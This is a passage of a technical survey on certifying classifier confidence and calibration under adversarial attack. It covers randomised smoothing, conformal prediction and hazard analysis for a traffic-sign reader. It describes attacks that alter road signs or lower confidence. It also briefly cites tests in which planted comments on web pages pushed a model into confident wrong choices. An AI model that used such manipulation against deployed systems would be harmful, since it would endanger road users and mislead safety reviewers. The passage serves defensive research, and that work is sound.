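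Suppose a system accepts a clean stop sign and labels it correctly, and for every image within $\epsilon$ of that sign, it either returns "stop" or rejects the image. An attacker alters the sign by up to $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one until it finds one that the original system accepts, then returns the system's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean sign is within range and the system accepts it. Any other image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the altered sign, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the clean one, so that image is at most $\epsilon$ from the clean sign. Since the system accepts the image, the label must be "stop". If the original system meets these conditions for 90% of signs, the new classifier is right on at least those 90%, whatever the attacker does within $\epsilon/2$.

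The new classifier is only theoretical, because for a CIFAR-10 image and an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 it would have to search up to $9^{3072}$ images. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust. It also leaves detectors some advantage, since resisting changes of 4/255 is easier than resisting changes of 8/255. The construction requires a detector that judges each image on its own, so it doesn't directly cover tests on whole batches.

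Its main use is to check published claims. The construction needs no more training data than the original detector, so a strong detection result implies that the same data are enough for a highly robust classifier. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. It is much more likely that the attacks used to test those 12 detectors were too weak than that the papers contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robustness.

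The argument doesn't depend on how a system decides what to reject, so it also applies to a confidence threshold. If a car's threshold of 0.95 caught every misreading an attacker could cause with changes of up to 8/255, and still accepted clean signs, the same classifier could in principle read signs correctly under any change of up to 4/255. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that only lower the confidence of right answers, because rejecting an altered image counts as a success for the defence.

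## Guaranteed bounds on confidence and calibration under attack

A certificate is a proven bound on how much any change to the input within the perturbation budget can alter a classifier's output. Unlike a test against known attacks, it also covers unknown attacks within that budget. Certificates exist for the predicted label and its confidence. Researchers have started to certify calibration too, but those guarantees are less complete.

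### Randomised smoothing

Exact certification methods either find an alteration to the input that changes the label or prove that none exists, but they struggle with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. They instead used randomised smoothing, an existing technique for which they proved a tighter guarantee.

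Smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that is easier to reason about. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise.

Suppose there are only two labels, and $f$ returns "stop" for a share $p$ of a sign's noisy copies. An attacker who alters the sign by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so $f$ must still return "stop" for most of the new copies. The shift does the most damage when the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, the share only falls to

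$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The label stays "stop" while this share is above one half, so $g$ has a certified radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, no alteration with an L2 size below 0.82 can change the label. With more than two classes, the radius is

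$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the most common label and the runner-up.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone, because any larger alteration would change the label of some classifier with the same shares.

Engineers can't compute the shares exactly, so they estimate them cautiously by running $f$ on a finite number of noisy copies. Each certificate therefore has a small probability of being wrong, which engineers choose and often set to 0.1%. If the evidence is too weak, $g$ abstains.

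Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because $f$ has to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within the radius.

| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
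| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1.0, the attacker can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Adversarial training of the underlying network has since raised certified accuracy. On a sample of 500 images, Emde and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 58% at a radius of 0.5 and 46% at 1.0 for these networks.

A car may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. If that image's label has a certified radius of 1.0 and the attacker moved the image by less than that, the smoothed classifier gives the original image the same label. A car that acts only on labels certified to this radius will therefore misread a sign under such an attack only if the classifier also misreads the unaltered sign. But an alteration of size 1.0 can also reduce an image's radius by as much as 1.0, so the original image needs a radius of 2.0 to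 guarantee that the altered one is still certified. In the table, that requirement lowers the guaranteed share from 37% to 19%.

### Bounding the confidence

The certified radius concerns how often $f$ returns a label and ignores how confident it is each time. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, proposed a way to bound the confidence as well. The smoothed confidence $\bar z$ is the average softmax probability of the predicted label over the noisy copies. The argument about shifting clouds applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so for every alteration up to size $R$,

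$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar z) - \frac R\sigma\Bigr) \;\le\; \bar z(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar z) + \frac R\sigma\Bigr).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a smoothed confidence of 0.95, the intervals are as follows, leaving sampling error aside.

| L2 radius | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| 0.25 | 0.874 | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 0.741 | 0.996 |
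| 1.0 | 0.361 | 0.9999 |

The same formula gives a guarantee against confident misclassification. If the smoothed confidence in "stop" is $p$, every wrong label starts with a probability of at most $1-p$. For one of them to reach a threshold $\tau$, the alteration must have a size of at least

$$\sigma\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\bigr).$$

When $p$ and $\tau$ are both 0.95 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 1.64, twice the 0.82 needed to bring "stop" down to one half. As with the linear classifier described earlier, the threshold only increases the change an attacker needs. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, just outside the guarantee.

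Kumar and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses the whole distribution of confidences over the noisy copies instead of only their average. The average confidence equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level $s$ between 0 and 1, the share of copies with confidence above $s$. The method bounds that share at every level with the formula above, then takes the area under the resulting curve.

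Suppose two signs both have an average confidence of 0.55, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5$. The bound based on the average gives both the interval from 0.19 to 0.87. If $f$ returns exactly 0.55 for every noisy copy of one sign, an alteration of this size can barely change the average, and with 100,000 copies the tighter bound gives 0.51 to 0.58. If $f$ returns 1 for 55% of the other sign's copies and 0 for the rest, the distribution adds no information beyond the average, so the interval stays at 0.19 to 0.87. When Emde and colleagues compared the two bounds on CIFAR-10, the tighter one gave narrower intervals throughout.

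Computing these bounds takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for most of their experiments. If a car's computer could process 10,000 copies a second, classifying one road sign would take ten seconds. With 1,000 copies it would take a tenth of a second, but the sampling error in the average confidence would be about 0.06 instead of 0.006.

### The worst-case Brier score

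Bounding how far each confidence can move is not enough to determine whether the confidences agree with accuracy, so Emde and colleagues combined the two kinds of certificate to bound calibration over a whole set of predictions. For each prediction, they require a certificate that the label can't change within the radius and an interval $[l_n, u_n]$ for the confidence.

If the label can't change, a right answer stays right and a wrong one stays wrong. The worst an attacker can do to the Brier score is therefore to push the confidence of every right answer down to $l_n$ and that of every wrong answer up to $u_n$:

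$$\text{worst-case Brier score} = \frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{n \text{ right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{n \text{ wrong}} u_n^2\Bigr].$$

No search is necessary, because each prediction contributes to the Brier score independently of the others. The table works it out for three predictions.

| Answer | Confidence | Certified interval | Squared gap without attack | Squared gap at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
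| Right | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.360 | 0.723 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.137 | 0.338 |

The intervals also show what a confidence threshold can guarantee. With a threshold of 0.95, the wrong answer can't pass, since its confidence can't exceed 0.85. With a threshold of 0.80, the car accepts the two right answers and rejects the wrong one when nobody attacks. In the worst case, it rejects both right answers and accepts the wrong one, because the right answers can fall to 0.70 and 0.55 while the wrong one rises to 0.85. An engineer could use the same certificates to count such cases over a whole test set.

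In the experiments, the worst-case Brier score of lightly smoothed networks roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. The score of networks smoothed with stronger noise rose by less than half, but it was worse to begin with.

### Why the worst-case ECE needs a search

The confidences that maximise the Brier score may give a low expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

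Take the three predictions again, with two bins split at 0.5. Without an attack, all three are in the upper bin, and the ECE is 0.10. The worst confidences for the Brier score are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.85. They are also all in the upper bin, where the gaps of 0.30, 0.45 and −0.85 nearly cancel, so the ECE drops to 0.03. To raise the ECE, the attacker should instead lower the confidence of the wrong answer to just under 0.5. It then sits alone in the lower bin and has nothing to cancel against, and the ECE rises to

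$$\frac{|0.30 + 0.45| + |-0.50|}{3} \approx 0.42.$$

Finding the worst case thus means choosing a bin for each prediction as well as a confidence within that bin. If $a_{n,m}$ is 1 when prediction $n$ is in bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the problem is to maximise

$$\frac1N \sum_{m} \Bigl|\sum_{n} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\Bigr|,$$

where each prediction goes into exactly one bin and its confidence $z_{n,m}$ lies both in that bin and in its certified interval. With 2,000 predictions that could each reach three bins, there are $3^{2000}$ possible assignments.

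Emde and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers to search for a good assignment. This method allows fractional assignments at first and alternates between adjusting the assignments and the confidences, while raising the penalty for breaking the constraints. It handles 7,000 predictions and 15 bins in under two minutes. On some tests, it found an ECE about 0.2 higher than the one found by gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE.

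The method is not guaranteed to find the worst assignment on this kind of problem, so Emde and colleagues call the result the *approximate* certified calibration error. If the search misses the worst assignment, the figure is too low and understates how badly calibrated the classifier could become under attack.

The Brier score does provide a strict upper limit on the ECE, though a looser one. As shown earlier, the ECE can't exceed the average gap between confidence and correctness. That average can't exceed the square root of the average squared gap. The worst-case ECE is therefore at most the square root of the worst-case Brier score. For the three predictions, this limit is 0.58, and the true worst case is 0.42.

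### Results on CIFAR-10

Emde and colleagues started with smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that were already adversarially trained against attacks on the predicted label. They then trained these networks against calibration attacks for ten more epochs, a method they call adversarial calibration training. At each step, the attacker alters the images to worsen either the Brier score or the ECE, and the network learns to give the altered images their true labels. The ECE version needs large batches of 2,048 images because the ECE is calculated over a set of predictions.

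For each radius and training method, the table gives the lowest approximate certified calibration error among networks whose certified accuracy is within three points of the highest.

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| The same, with ten more passes | 10.0% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
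| Attacks on the Brier score | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Attacks on the ECE | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |
| *Certified accuracy of these networks* | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |

At a radius of 1.0, training on attacks on the expected calibration error (ECE) lowered that error from 56.4% to 47.1%. Longer standard training alone gave about half of that improvement. At smaller radii, training on calibration attacks added little or nothing beyond the longer training. The gains at radius 1.0 were about 4 to 11 points on three other sets of small images, but only about 2 points on ImageNet.

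The figures in each row come from different networks, so the rise from 10.9% to 56.4% overstates how fast a single network gets worse. The network with an ECE of 56.4% at radius 1.0 already has an ECE of 16.2% at radius 0.05, where its certified accuracy is 61%. Its worst-case Brier score at radius 1.0 is 36.25%, which strictly limits its ECE to 60.2%, so the true worst case is at most 3.8 percentage points above the value found by the heuristic search. The network with an ECE of 10.9% at radius 0.05 has a worst-case Brier score of 8.7% and a strict limit of 29.5%, so its true worst case could be up to 18.6 points above the value found.

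These figures describe the worst case that the certificates allow. An actual attack may do less damage, since the certified intervals are conservative and an attacker may be unable to reach the ends of all of them at once.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation includes only predictions with certified labels. At a radius of 1.0, the networks provably keep the right label on just 35 to 38% of images. Some of the remaining images have certified wrong labels, which the calculation also includes. The others have no certificate, so the calculation leaves them out and proves nothing about their confidences. If half of all predictions had a certificate and their ECE could reach 60.2%, the only proven limit on ECE for the whole test set would be $0.5 \times 0.602 + 0.5 \times 1$, or about 80%.

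At small radii, networks with high certified accuracy also tended to have good certified calibration, but at large radii the relationship reversed. Emde and colleagues suggest that a wide margin between the two leading labels makes the predicted label harder to change but can also make the network overconfident.

### CalCErt and bounds from the gradient

Smoothing changes the classifier and needs thousands of noisy copies. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to certify calibration for medical image classifiers that somebody has already trained, without changing them. Their method gives a separate bound for each bin of confidences. If $A_k(\delta)$ is the accuracy in bin $k$ under an attack and $P_k(\delta)$ is the average confidence, the claimed bound is

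$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \;\le\; \widehat{\text{Cal}}_k + \epsilon_k + L_k R.$$

$\widehat{\text{Cal}}_k$ is the gap between accuracy and confidence on clean images. $\epsilon_k$ allows for sampling error, and $L_k R$ is the most that an alteration of size $R$ should change the confidence. $L_k$ is meant to be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the confidence can change with the image. The method uses only images whose confidence is at least $L_k R$ from the bin's edges, to stop them from moving between bins.

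Suppose a bin holds 100 images with an average confidence of 0.85, and the classifier gets 80 of them right. The clean gap is 0.05. The sampling term, from Hoeffding's inequality, is $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2 \times 100)} \approx 0.14$. If $L_k$ is 2 and the radius is 0.1, the last term is 0.2. The bound is then $0.05 + 0.14 + 0.2 = 0.39$.

Fillioux and colleagues tested this at an L2 radius of 0.1 on 11 medical datasets, with random noise and four gradient-based attacks. For Vision Transformers on the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90 to 99% of bins. Two simpler methods use the calibration error measured on altered images as the bound, and their bounds held in 34 to 48% of bins. This is roughly the expected rate for an estimate with no safety margin, because the true value is often above it.

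The high coverage comes partly from loose bounds, since even a bound of 1 would have held in every bin. For the two smaller Vision Transformers, the bound differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Coverage was lower on the three datasets with a shift between training and test images, and for a ResNet-18 it fell from at least 95% to between 23% and 57%.

The more basic problem is that the method uses the size of the gradient at the original image instead of computing a Lipschitz constant. The gradient measures how steep the confidence is at that one point, but a true bound has to hold everywhere within the radius. Fillioux and colleagues describe the gradient as a first-order approximation, and Cohen and colleagues note that computing such a bound is intractable for general networks.

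The approximation can fail badly when a classifier is very confident, because the softmax is nearly flat there. Suppose a two-class classifier's logit changes by 50 per unit of L2 distance, and an image has a logit of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. The gradient of the confidence has a size of 0.12, so for a radius of 0.1 the method gives a maximum drop in confidence of about 0.012. But an alteration of that size can lower the logit from 6 to 1, and the confidence to 0.73. The same flatness made the extremely confident text classifiers described earlier look robust.

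The sampling term has a related weakness. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much accuracy on a sample can differ from accuracy on the population it came from, but not how much an attack can change accuracy. If an attacker flips half the labels in a bin with 1,000 images, accuracy might fall from 0.97 to about 0.49, while the sampling term is only 0.04 and shrinks as the sample grows.

A real Lipschitz constant would solve this for bins above 0.5. No label has a probability above 0.5 at the decision boundary, so the label can't change if the confidence provably stays above 0.5 throughout the radius. The sampling term would then only have to cover sampling error. CalCErt uses the gradient instead of a real constant, which provides no such proof, so its bound is better understood as an estimate that held in most tests. Fillioux and colleagues present the work as an exploratory first step. Their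 gradient attacks tried to change the label, and an attack designed to disrupt calibration might break the bound more often.

### Sets of labels instead of a confidence

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A self-driving car could act when the set contains one label and use its fallback otherwise.

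The method needs labelled calibration images that the classifier hasn't trained on. Suppose there are 99. The engineer records the probability the classifier gives each image's true label and takes the tenth smallest of these scores as a cut-off $q$. For a new image, the set contains every label with a probability of at least $q$. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

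The 90% is an average over all images. If 60% of the sets contain a single label and all the misses are among those, the car is wrong on one in six of the signs it acts on.

An attack breaks the assumption that the new image comes from the same source. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce how often the sets contain the true label. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2022 and proposed a fix based on randomised smoothing.

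The repaired version includes every label that could have passed the cut-off before the attack. For each label, it computes the highest score that any image within the radius of the attacked one could have. The original image is within that radius, so the new set contains every label in the original set. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes this as the argument behind almost all methods that use smoothing. The original set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, so the new set does too, whatever the attacker does within the radius.

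The guarantee requires larger prediction sets. Suppose the smoothed classifier gives four road signs probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, the cut-off is 0.20 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The smoothing formula gives the lowest value to which an attack could have reduced a score that started above the cut-off.

| Radius | Lowest score that enters the set | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1 |
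| 0.25 | 0.090 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 4 |

At a radius of 0.25, the car would already use its fallback for this sign, even if nobody had altered it. Much recent work aims to make the sets smaller or reduce the computation. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness* credits Yan and colleagues with two methods from 2024 that made the sets considerably smaller. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a proven limit on how steeply their outputs can change. If a score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the method can allow for a change of $LR$ without using noisy copies. The formula resembles CalCErt's last term, but here $L$ is a proven bound.

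*One Sample is Enough* needs only one noisy copy per image. The prediction set depends on the random noise, so the paper bounds the probability that the set contains the true label. With Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$, an alteration of size $R$ can reduce coverage from $c$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(c) - R/\sigma)$. This function curves upwards, so the bound also applies to the average coverage over many images. Keeping 90% coverage against alterations of half the noise level therefore requires a target of 96.3% on clean images. The noise must be fresh each time, because an attacker can break the coverage if it is fixed.

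Robust sets keep the true label but may grow too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible. In the car, such an attack would trigger the fallback, much as an underconfidence attack does.

### Adaptive sets and attackers with no budget

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption about the source of the images and adjusts the cut-off as it goes. The system keeps a working miss rate $a_t$ and uses it to choose the cut-off for the next image. After each image it learns the true label and updates

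$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size and $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if not. Each miss lowers $a_t$ and makes later sets larger. If $a_t$ drops to zero or below, the set contains every label and can't miss, so $a_t$ never falls further than one step below zero.

Adding up the updates over $T$ images gives

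$$\sum_{t=1}^T m_t = \alpha T + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $a_1$ all at 0.01, at most 1,001 of 100,000 images can be misses, even if an attacker chooses every image with no limit on its size.

This guarantee has the same limits as Foster and Vohra's theorem. It requires the true label after each prediction. An attacker who supplies only 100 of the signs could also make the car miss all of them. If the attacker supplies many more, the guarantee still holds because the sets grow until they contain every label.

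### Norm, radius and data

The other bounds in this section, from smoothing to robust conformal sets, hold only for the alterations named in their threat model. Most use the L2 norm, because Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in that norm. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of about 4.6 steps to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, so it doesn't cover the usual L-infinity budget of 8 steps. At a radius of 0.05, the certified calibration error was fairly low, at 10.9%, mainly because the attacker can do almost nothing within that radius. An attacker could change only 162 of the image's 3,072 values by a single step.

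A certificate covers only alterations within a radius chosen before the attack, and gives no guarantee for one even slightly larger. Real attackers may not stay within such a limit. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

A certificate for a single image holds regardless of where the image came from, but it applies to wrong labels as well as right ones. If the smoothed classifier misreads an unaltered sign with a confidence of 0.99, the certificate can guarantee that no perturbation within the certified radius will correct the label. An attacker can exploit such errors by selecting these signs, without perturbing them.

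Certified accuracy, the worst-case Brier score and the worst-case ECE are measured on a test set. They apply to a car on the road only if the signs it encounters, before anyone alters them, resemble those in the test set. Robust conformal prediction likewise assumes that the unaltered signs resemble its calibration images, and that those images are labeled correctly. These guarantees do not cover an attacker who can choose the original signs or tamper with the calibration data, however small the alteration to each image.

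## Whether a hazard analysis can rely on confidence

A hazard analysis of the car has to find safeguards for the case in which the classifier reads a stop sign as "50 km/h". Many analysts would enter the confidence threshold as one of them, on the strength of an argument that usually stays unwritten:

1. The classifier is calibrated on test data.
2. The signs the car meets in use resemble the test data.
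3. So answers accepted above the threshold are rarely wrong.
4. So the fallback catches most of the remaining mistakes.

An analyst who accepts this argument gives safety credit to the threshold, so the other safeguards can be weaker. Suppose the classifier misreads 3% of signs and the analysis tolerates one uncorrected misreading in 100,000 signs. Without the threshold, the other safeguards together may miss at most one misreading in 3,000. If the threshold catches 92% of misreadings, they may miss up to one in 240 of the rest.

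### The four premises under attack

Calibration on test data is the easiest premise to check, and attackers can do little about it as long as they can't reach the data or its labels. The trouble is that a low ECE doesn't establish what step 3 claims. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the car accepts and $\bar c$ their average confidence, and let one of the bins begin exactly at the threshold. The gap between confidence and accuracy among accepted answers can then be as large as $\text{ECE}/a$, so all that follows is

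$$\text{selective risk} \;\le\; (1-\bar c) + \frac{\text{ECE}}{a}.$$

With an ECE of 0.02, which most engineers would call good, and an average confidence of 0.98, the car may misclassify 4.2% of the signs it accepts if it accepts 90% of all signs, and 6% if it accepts half.

A hazard analysis can avoid this problem by counting mistakes among accepted readings instead of using the ECE. If $n$ accepted test readings contain no mistake, the true error rate is below about $3/n$, with a 5% chance that this conclusion is wrong. So 3,000 accepted readings without a mistake support a claim of at most about one mistake in 1,000, but only for signs like those in the test.

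The obvious objection to premise 2 is that an attacker's signs are not like those in the test. The best reply comes from reliability engineering. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimate the probability that a random input will be misclassified. They combine an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use, with tests of how often small alterations change the label. In their view, the proportion of alterations near a given image that are harmful matters more than whether a harmful one exists, since every application tolerates some risk.

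The probability for a random input seems to be the right measure for dust, rain and sensor noise. But it is almost useless for assessing the risk from an attacker, who doesn't draw inputs at random. As the linear classifier showed, chosen changes to the pixels have far more effect than random changes of the same size.

If attacked signs are rare enough, the population as a whole still resembles the test data. As the formula for the attacked share showed, this protects only a fleet's average, and only while that share stays well below the clean error rate.

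Step 3 has the same weakness. "Rarely wrong" describes an average, and it can stay true even if the classifier misreads every attacked sign. A certified bound on the confidence would make it a claim about each sign, at least within the certified radius. Step 3 has no support against an attacker who isn't confined to that radius.

Step 4 has a flaw even without an attacker. Low confidence is what triggers the fallback, so the fallback can't catch a mistake whose confidence was high. If $E$ is the error rate over all answers and $r$ the selective risk, the share of mistakes that the fallback catches is

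$$1 - \frac{a\,r}{E}.$$

This figure is 92% for the SelectiveNet version described earlier that accepts 77.8% of images. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack reduced it to almost zero without changing any labels.

A fallback can have triggers besides confidence. This is the most useful defence of step 4, but it means the hazard analysis relies on those triggers rather than on confidence.

### One input and one network

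The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If a classifier misreads one sign in 100 and a separate device overlooks one misreading in 20, one sign in 2,000 is misread without being caught. The multiplication is wrong when a single event, which analysts call a common cause, can defeat both safeguards together.

The classifier computes its label and its confidence from the same image with the same weights, and the two computations differ only in the last step. An alteration that pushes the logit for "50 km/h" far enough above the others produces both the wrong label and high confidence, so an attacker doesn't have to achieve them separately.

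The web-page tests by Li and colleagues, described earlier, show how wrong the multiplication can be. On clean pages, the model Jev 1.13 chose wrongly on about 75 of 1,440 pages, with a confidence of 0.95 or more on 2 of them. An analyst might infer that 2.7% of mistakes pass a threshold of 0.95. When a comment on the page gave false evidence, the model chose wrongly on about 913 pages, so the analyst would expect about 24 mistakes to pass, but 317 did. The comment that caused the mistakes also made them 13 times as likely to pass the threshold.

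A published template for safety arguments has the same weak point. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) diagram an argument that a learned component is acceptably safe. One branch of the argument is that the system masks any hazardous output that crosses a safety threshold. They state explicitly that this branch assumes the system can detect the crossing. If the system uses the classifier's own confidence to detect it, an attack on the classifier invalidates the assumption.

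A second safeguard helps less the more it has in common with the first. A second network behind the same camera receives the same altered image, and attacks computed on one network often work on another, as the tests on ensembles showed. A second camera at a different angle still captures the altered sign. Radar doesn't read signs, so a sticker on a stop sign doesn't affect its detection of a truck crossing the junction. A stored map that lists the stop sign depends on neither the sign nor the camera, though it has other weaknesses, such as roadworks, an old edition or a jammed satellite signal. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, similarly allows engineers to split a demanding safety requirement between two hardware or software elements only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

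### How confidence can deviate, and what else can catch it

A hazard analysis asks of every signal what happens if it is too high, too low or otherwise wrong. For the traffic-sign system the answers look like this:

| Deviation | Example | What the car does | Possible harm | Safeguard that uses another signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high on a wrong answer | Stop sign read as "50 km/h" at 0.97 | Drives into the junction | Collision with crossing traffic | Stored map of stop signs; radar that brakes for crossing vehicles |
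| Too low on a right answer | Stop sign read as "stop" at 0.60 | Goes to its fallback, slows down early and alerts the driver | Rear-end collision; a driver who learns to ignore alerts | Map that confirms the sign; count of fallbacks at each location |
| Wrongly ranked | Misreadings at 0.97, correct readings at 0.90 | Acts on the misreadings and declines the correct ones | Both of the harms above, and a stricter threshold discards correct readings first | People who check accepted readings picked at random, without regard to confidence |

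The random checks need few samples to find a fault that affects many signs. If 1% of accepted readings are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one mistake 95% of the time. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss tampering that affects one sign in a million. To catch that, the fleet would need to report every place where its readings disagree with the map, however confident the classifier was.

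Analyses tend to leave out the middle row because a fallback looks safe by definition. Slowing down is harmless on an empty road but not in dense traffic, and a car that declines to classify 10% of signs would slow down ten times on a trip with 100 signs. Stopping at the side of the road, the fallback that Weiss and Tonella suggested, is possible only where there is room to pull over. In a hospital, every scan that a classifier refers to a doctor lengthens the queue for urgent patients. An underconfidence attack can cause any of these harms.

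A stricter threshold causes unnecessary fallbacks, and an analyst can weigh their harm against that of the mistakes it prevents. On the clean web pages of Li and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 rejected 7 more mistakes and 153 more correct answers. The higher threshold is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about 22 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. The figures for a car would differ, but an analyst still has to make this comparison, and can't count the harm of an unnecessary fallback as zero.

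Smith and colleagues offer a more general scheme, called hazard contribution modes, for analysts to use alongside the usual lists of component failures. It sorts a learned component's hazardous outputs by whether the output was accurate and whether the performance was expected. Performance is expected if the component does at least as well on inputs the requirements cover as it did in validation.

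| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | A counterpart in the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system precisely locates old lane markings that no longer apply | A correct reading of a sign that roadworks have suspended |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make lane edges seem further away than they are | An ordinary misreading at 0.96, one of the 4% that calibration allows |
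| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left as it learned to, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | Correct readings whose confidence an attacker has lowered, so that cars brake at one junction |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | A stop sign altered to read "50 km/h" with high confidence |

The scheme is valuable for the two rows marked accurate, because a conventional list of failures starts from wrong outputs and would miss an attack that leaves every label correct.

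Its treatment of attackers is less convincing. Smith and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations under "expected with error", among the sensor errors. The table above puts them under "unexpected with error" instead, and the choice has consequences. Smith and colleagues think that prevention can largely manage the expected modes, through better training data, objectives and testing. For the unexpected ones they look to detection while the system runs, recovery, and safeguards elsewhere in the design, such as diverse implementations with a monitor that notices when they disagree. An attacker who adapts to whatever the designers did in training belongs with the problems that prevention doesn't solve. (Smith and colleagues say that their list of causes is incomplete, and that the effects depend on the particular system.)

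### Who can reach the input, and with what

Most experiments in this field let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255. This seems an unrealistic model of an attack on a car. To change individual pixels, an attacker would have to intercept the data between the camera and the network. With that access, they could replace the whole image or set the confidence to 0.99 directly, so they would have no reason to stay within 8/255.

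Someone standing next to the sign has easy access, and the usual budgets don't describe what they can do either. If a sticker covers 5% of a 32-by-32-pixel image of a sign and changes the values underneath by 0.5 on average, the change has an L2 size of at least 6.2. The certified radius in most of the results above is 1.0 or less. A norm also doesn't capture the real limits on a sticker, such as the range of distances and angles from which it has to work.

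Someone who can alter a stop sign to fool a car's classifier can also unscrew the sign or hang a bag over it. The car therefore needs a safeguard against a missing stop sign, and confidence can't be that safeguard because the classifier has no sign to classify. A map or a radar that deals with the missing sign will usually deal with the altered one as well. Sceptics sometimes cite a vandal's simpler tools as a reason to ignore adversarial examples, but for a hazard analysis they are a reason to require a safeguard that doesn't depend on confidence.

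Small perturbation budgets are more realistic where people upload files. Someone trying to get an AI-generated image past a detector controls every pixel and can retry as often as the site allows, but the image must still look right to viewers. A fraudster who adds transactions to a bank's graph is limited in how many they can add. The attackers described by Li and colleagues wrote comments on a web page, and no norm applies to comments.

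A test with norm-bounded attacks is informative mainly when the system fails it. If the system fails at a bound of 8/255, less restricted attackers would probably succeed too. A pass does not show how the system handles attacks outside the bound, such as stickers, rotated signs and forged comments.

### Failure rates that safety standards ask for

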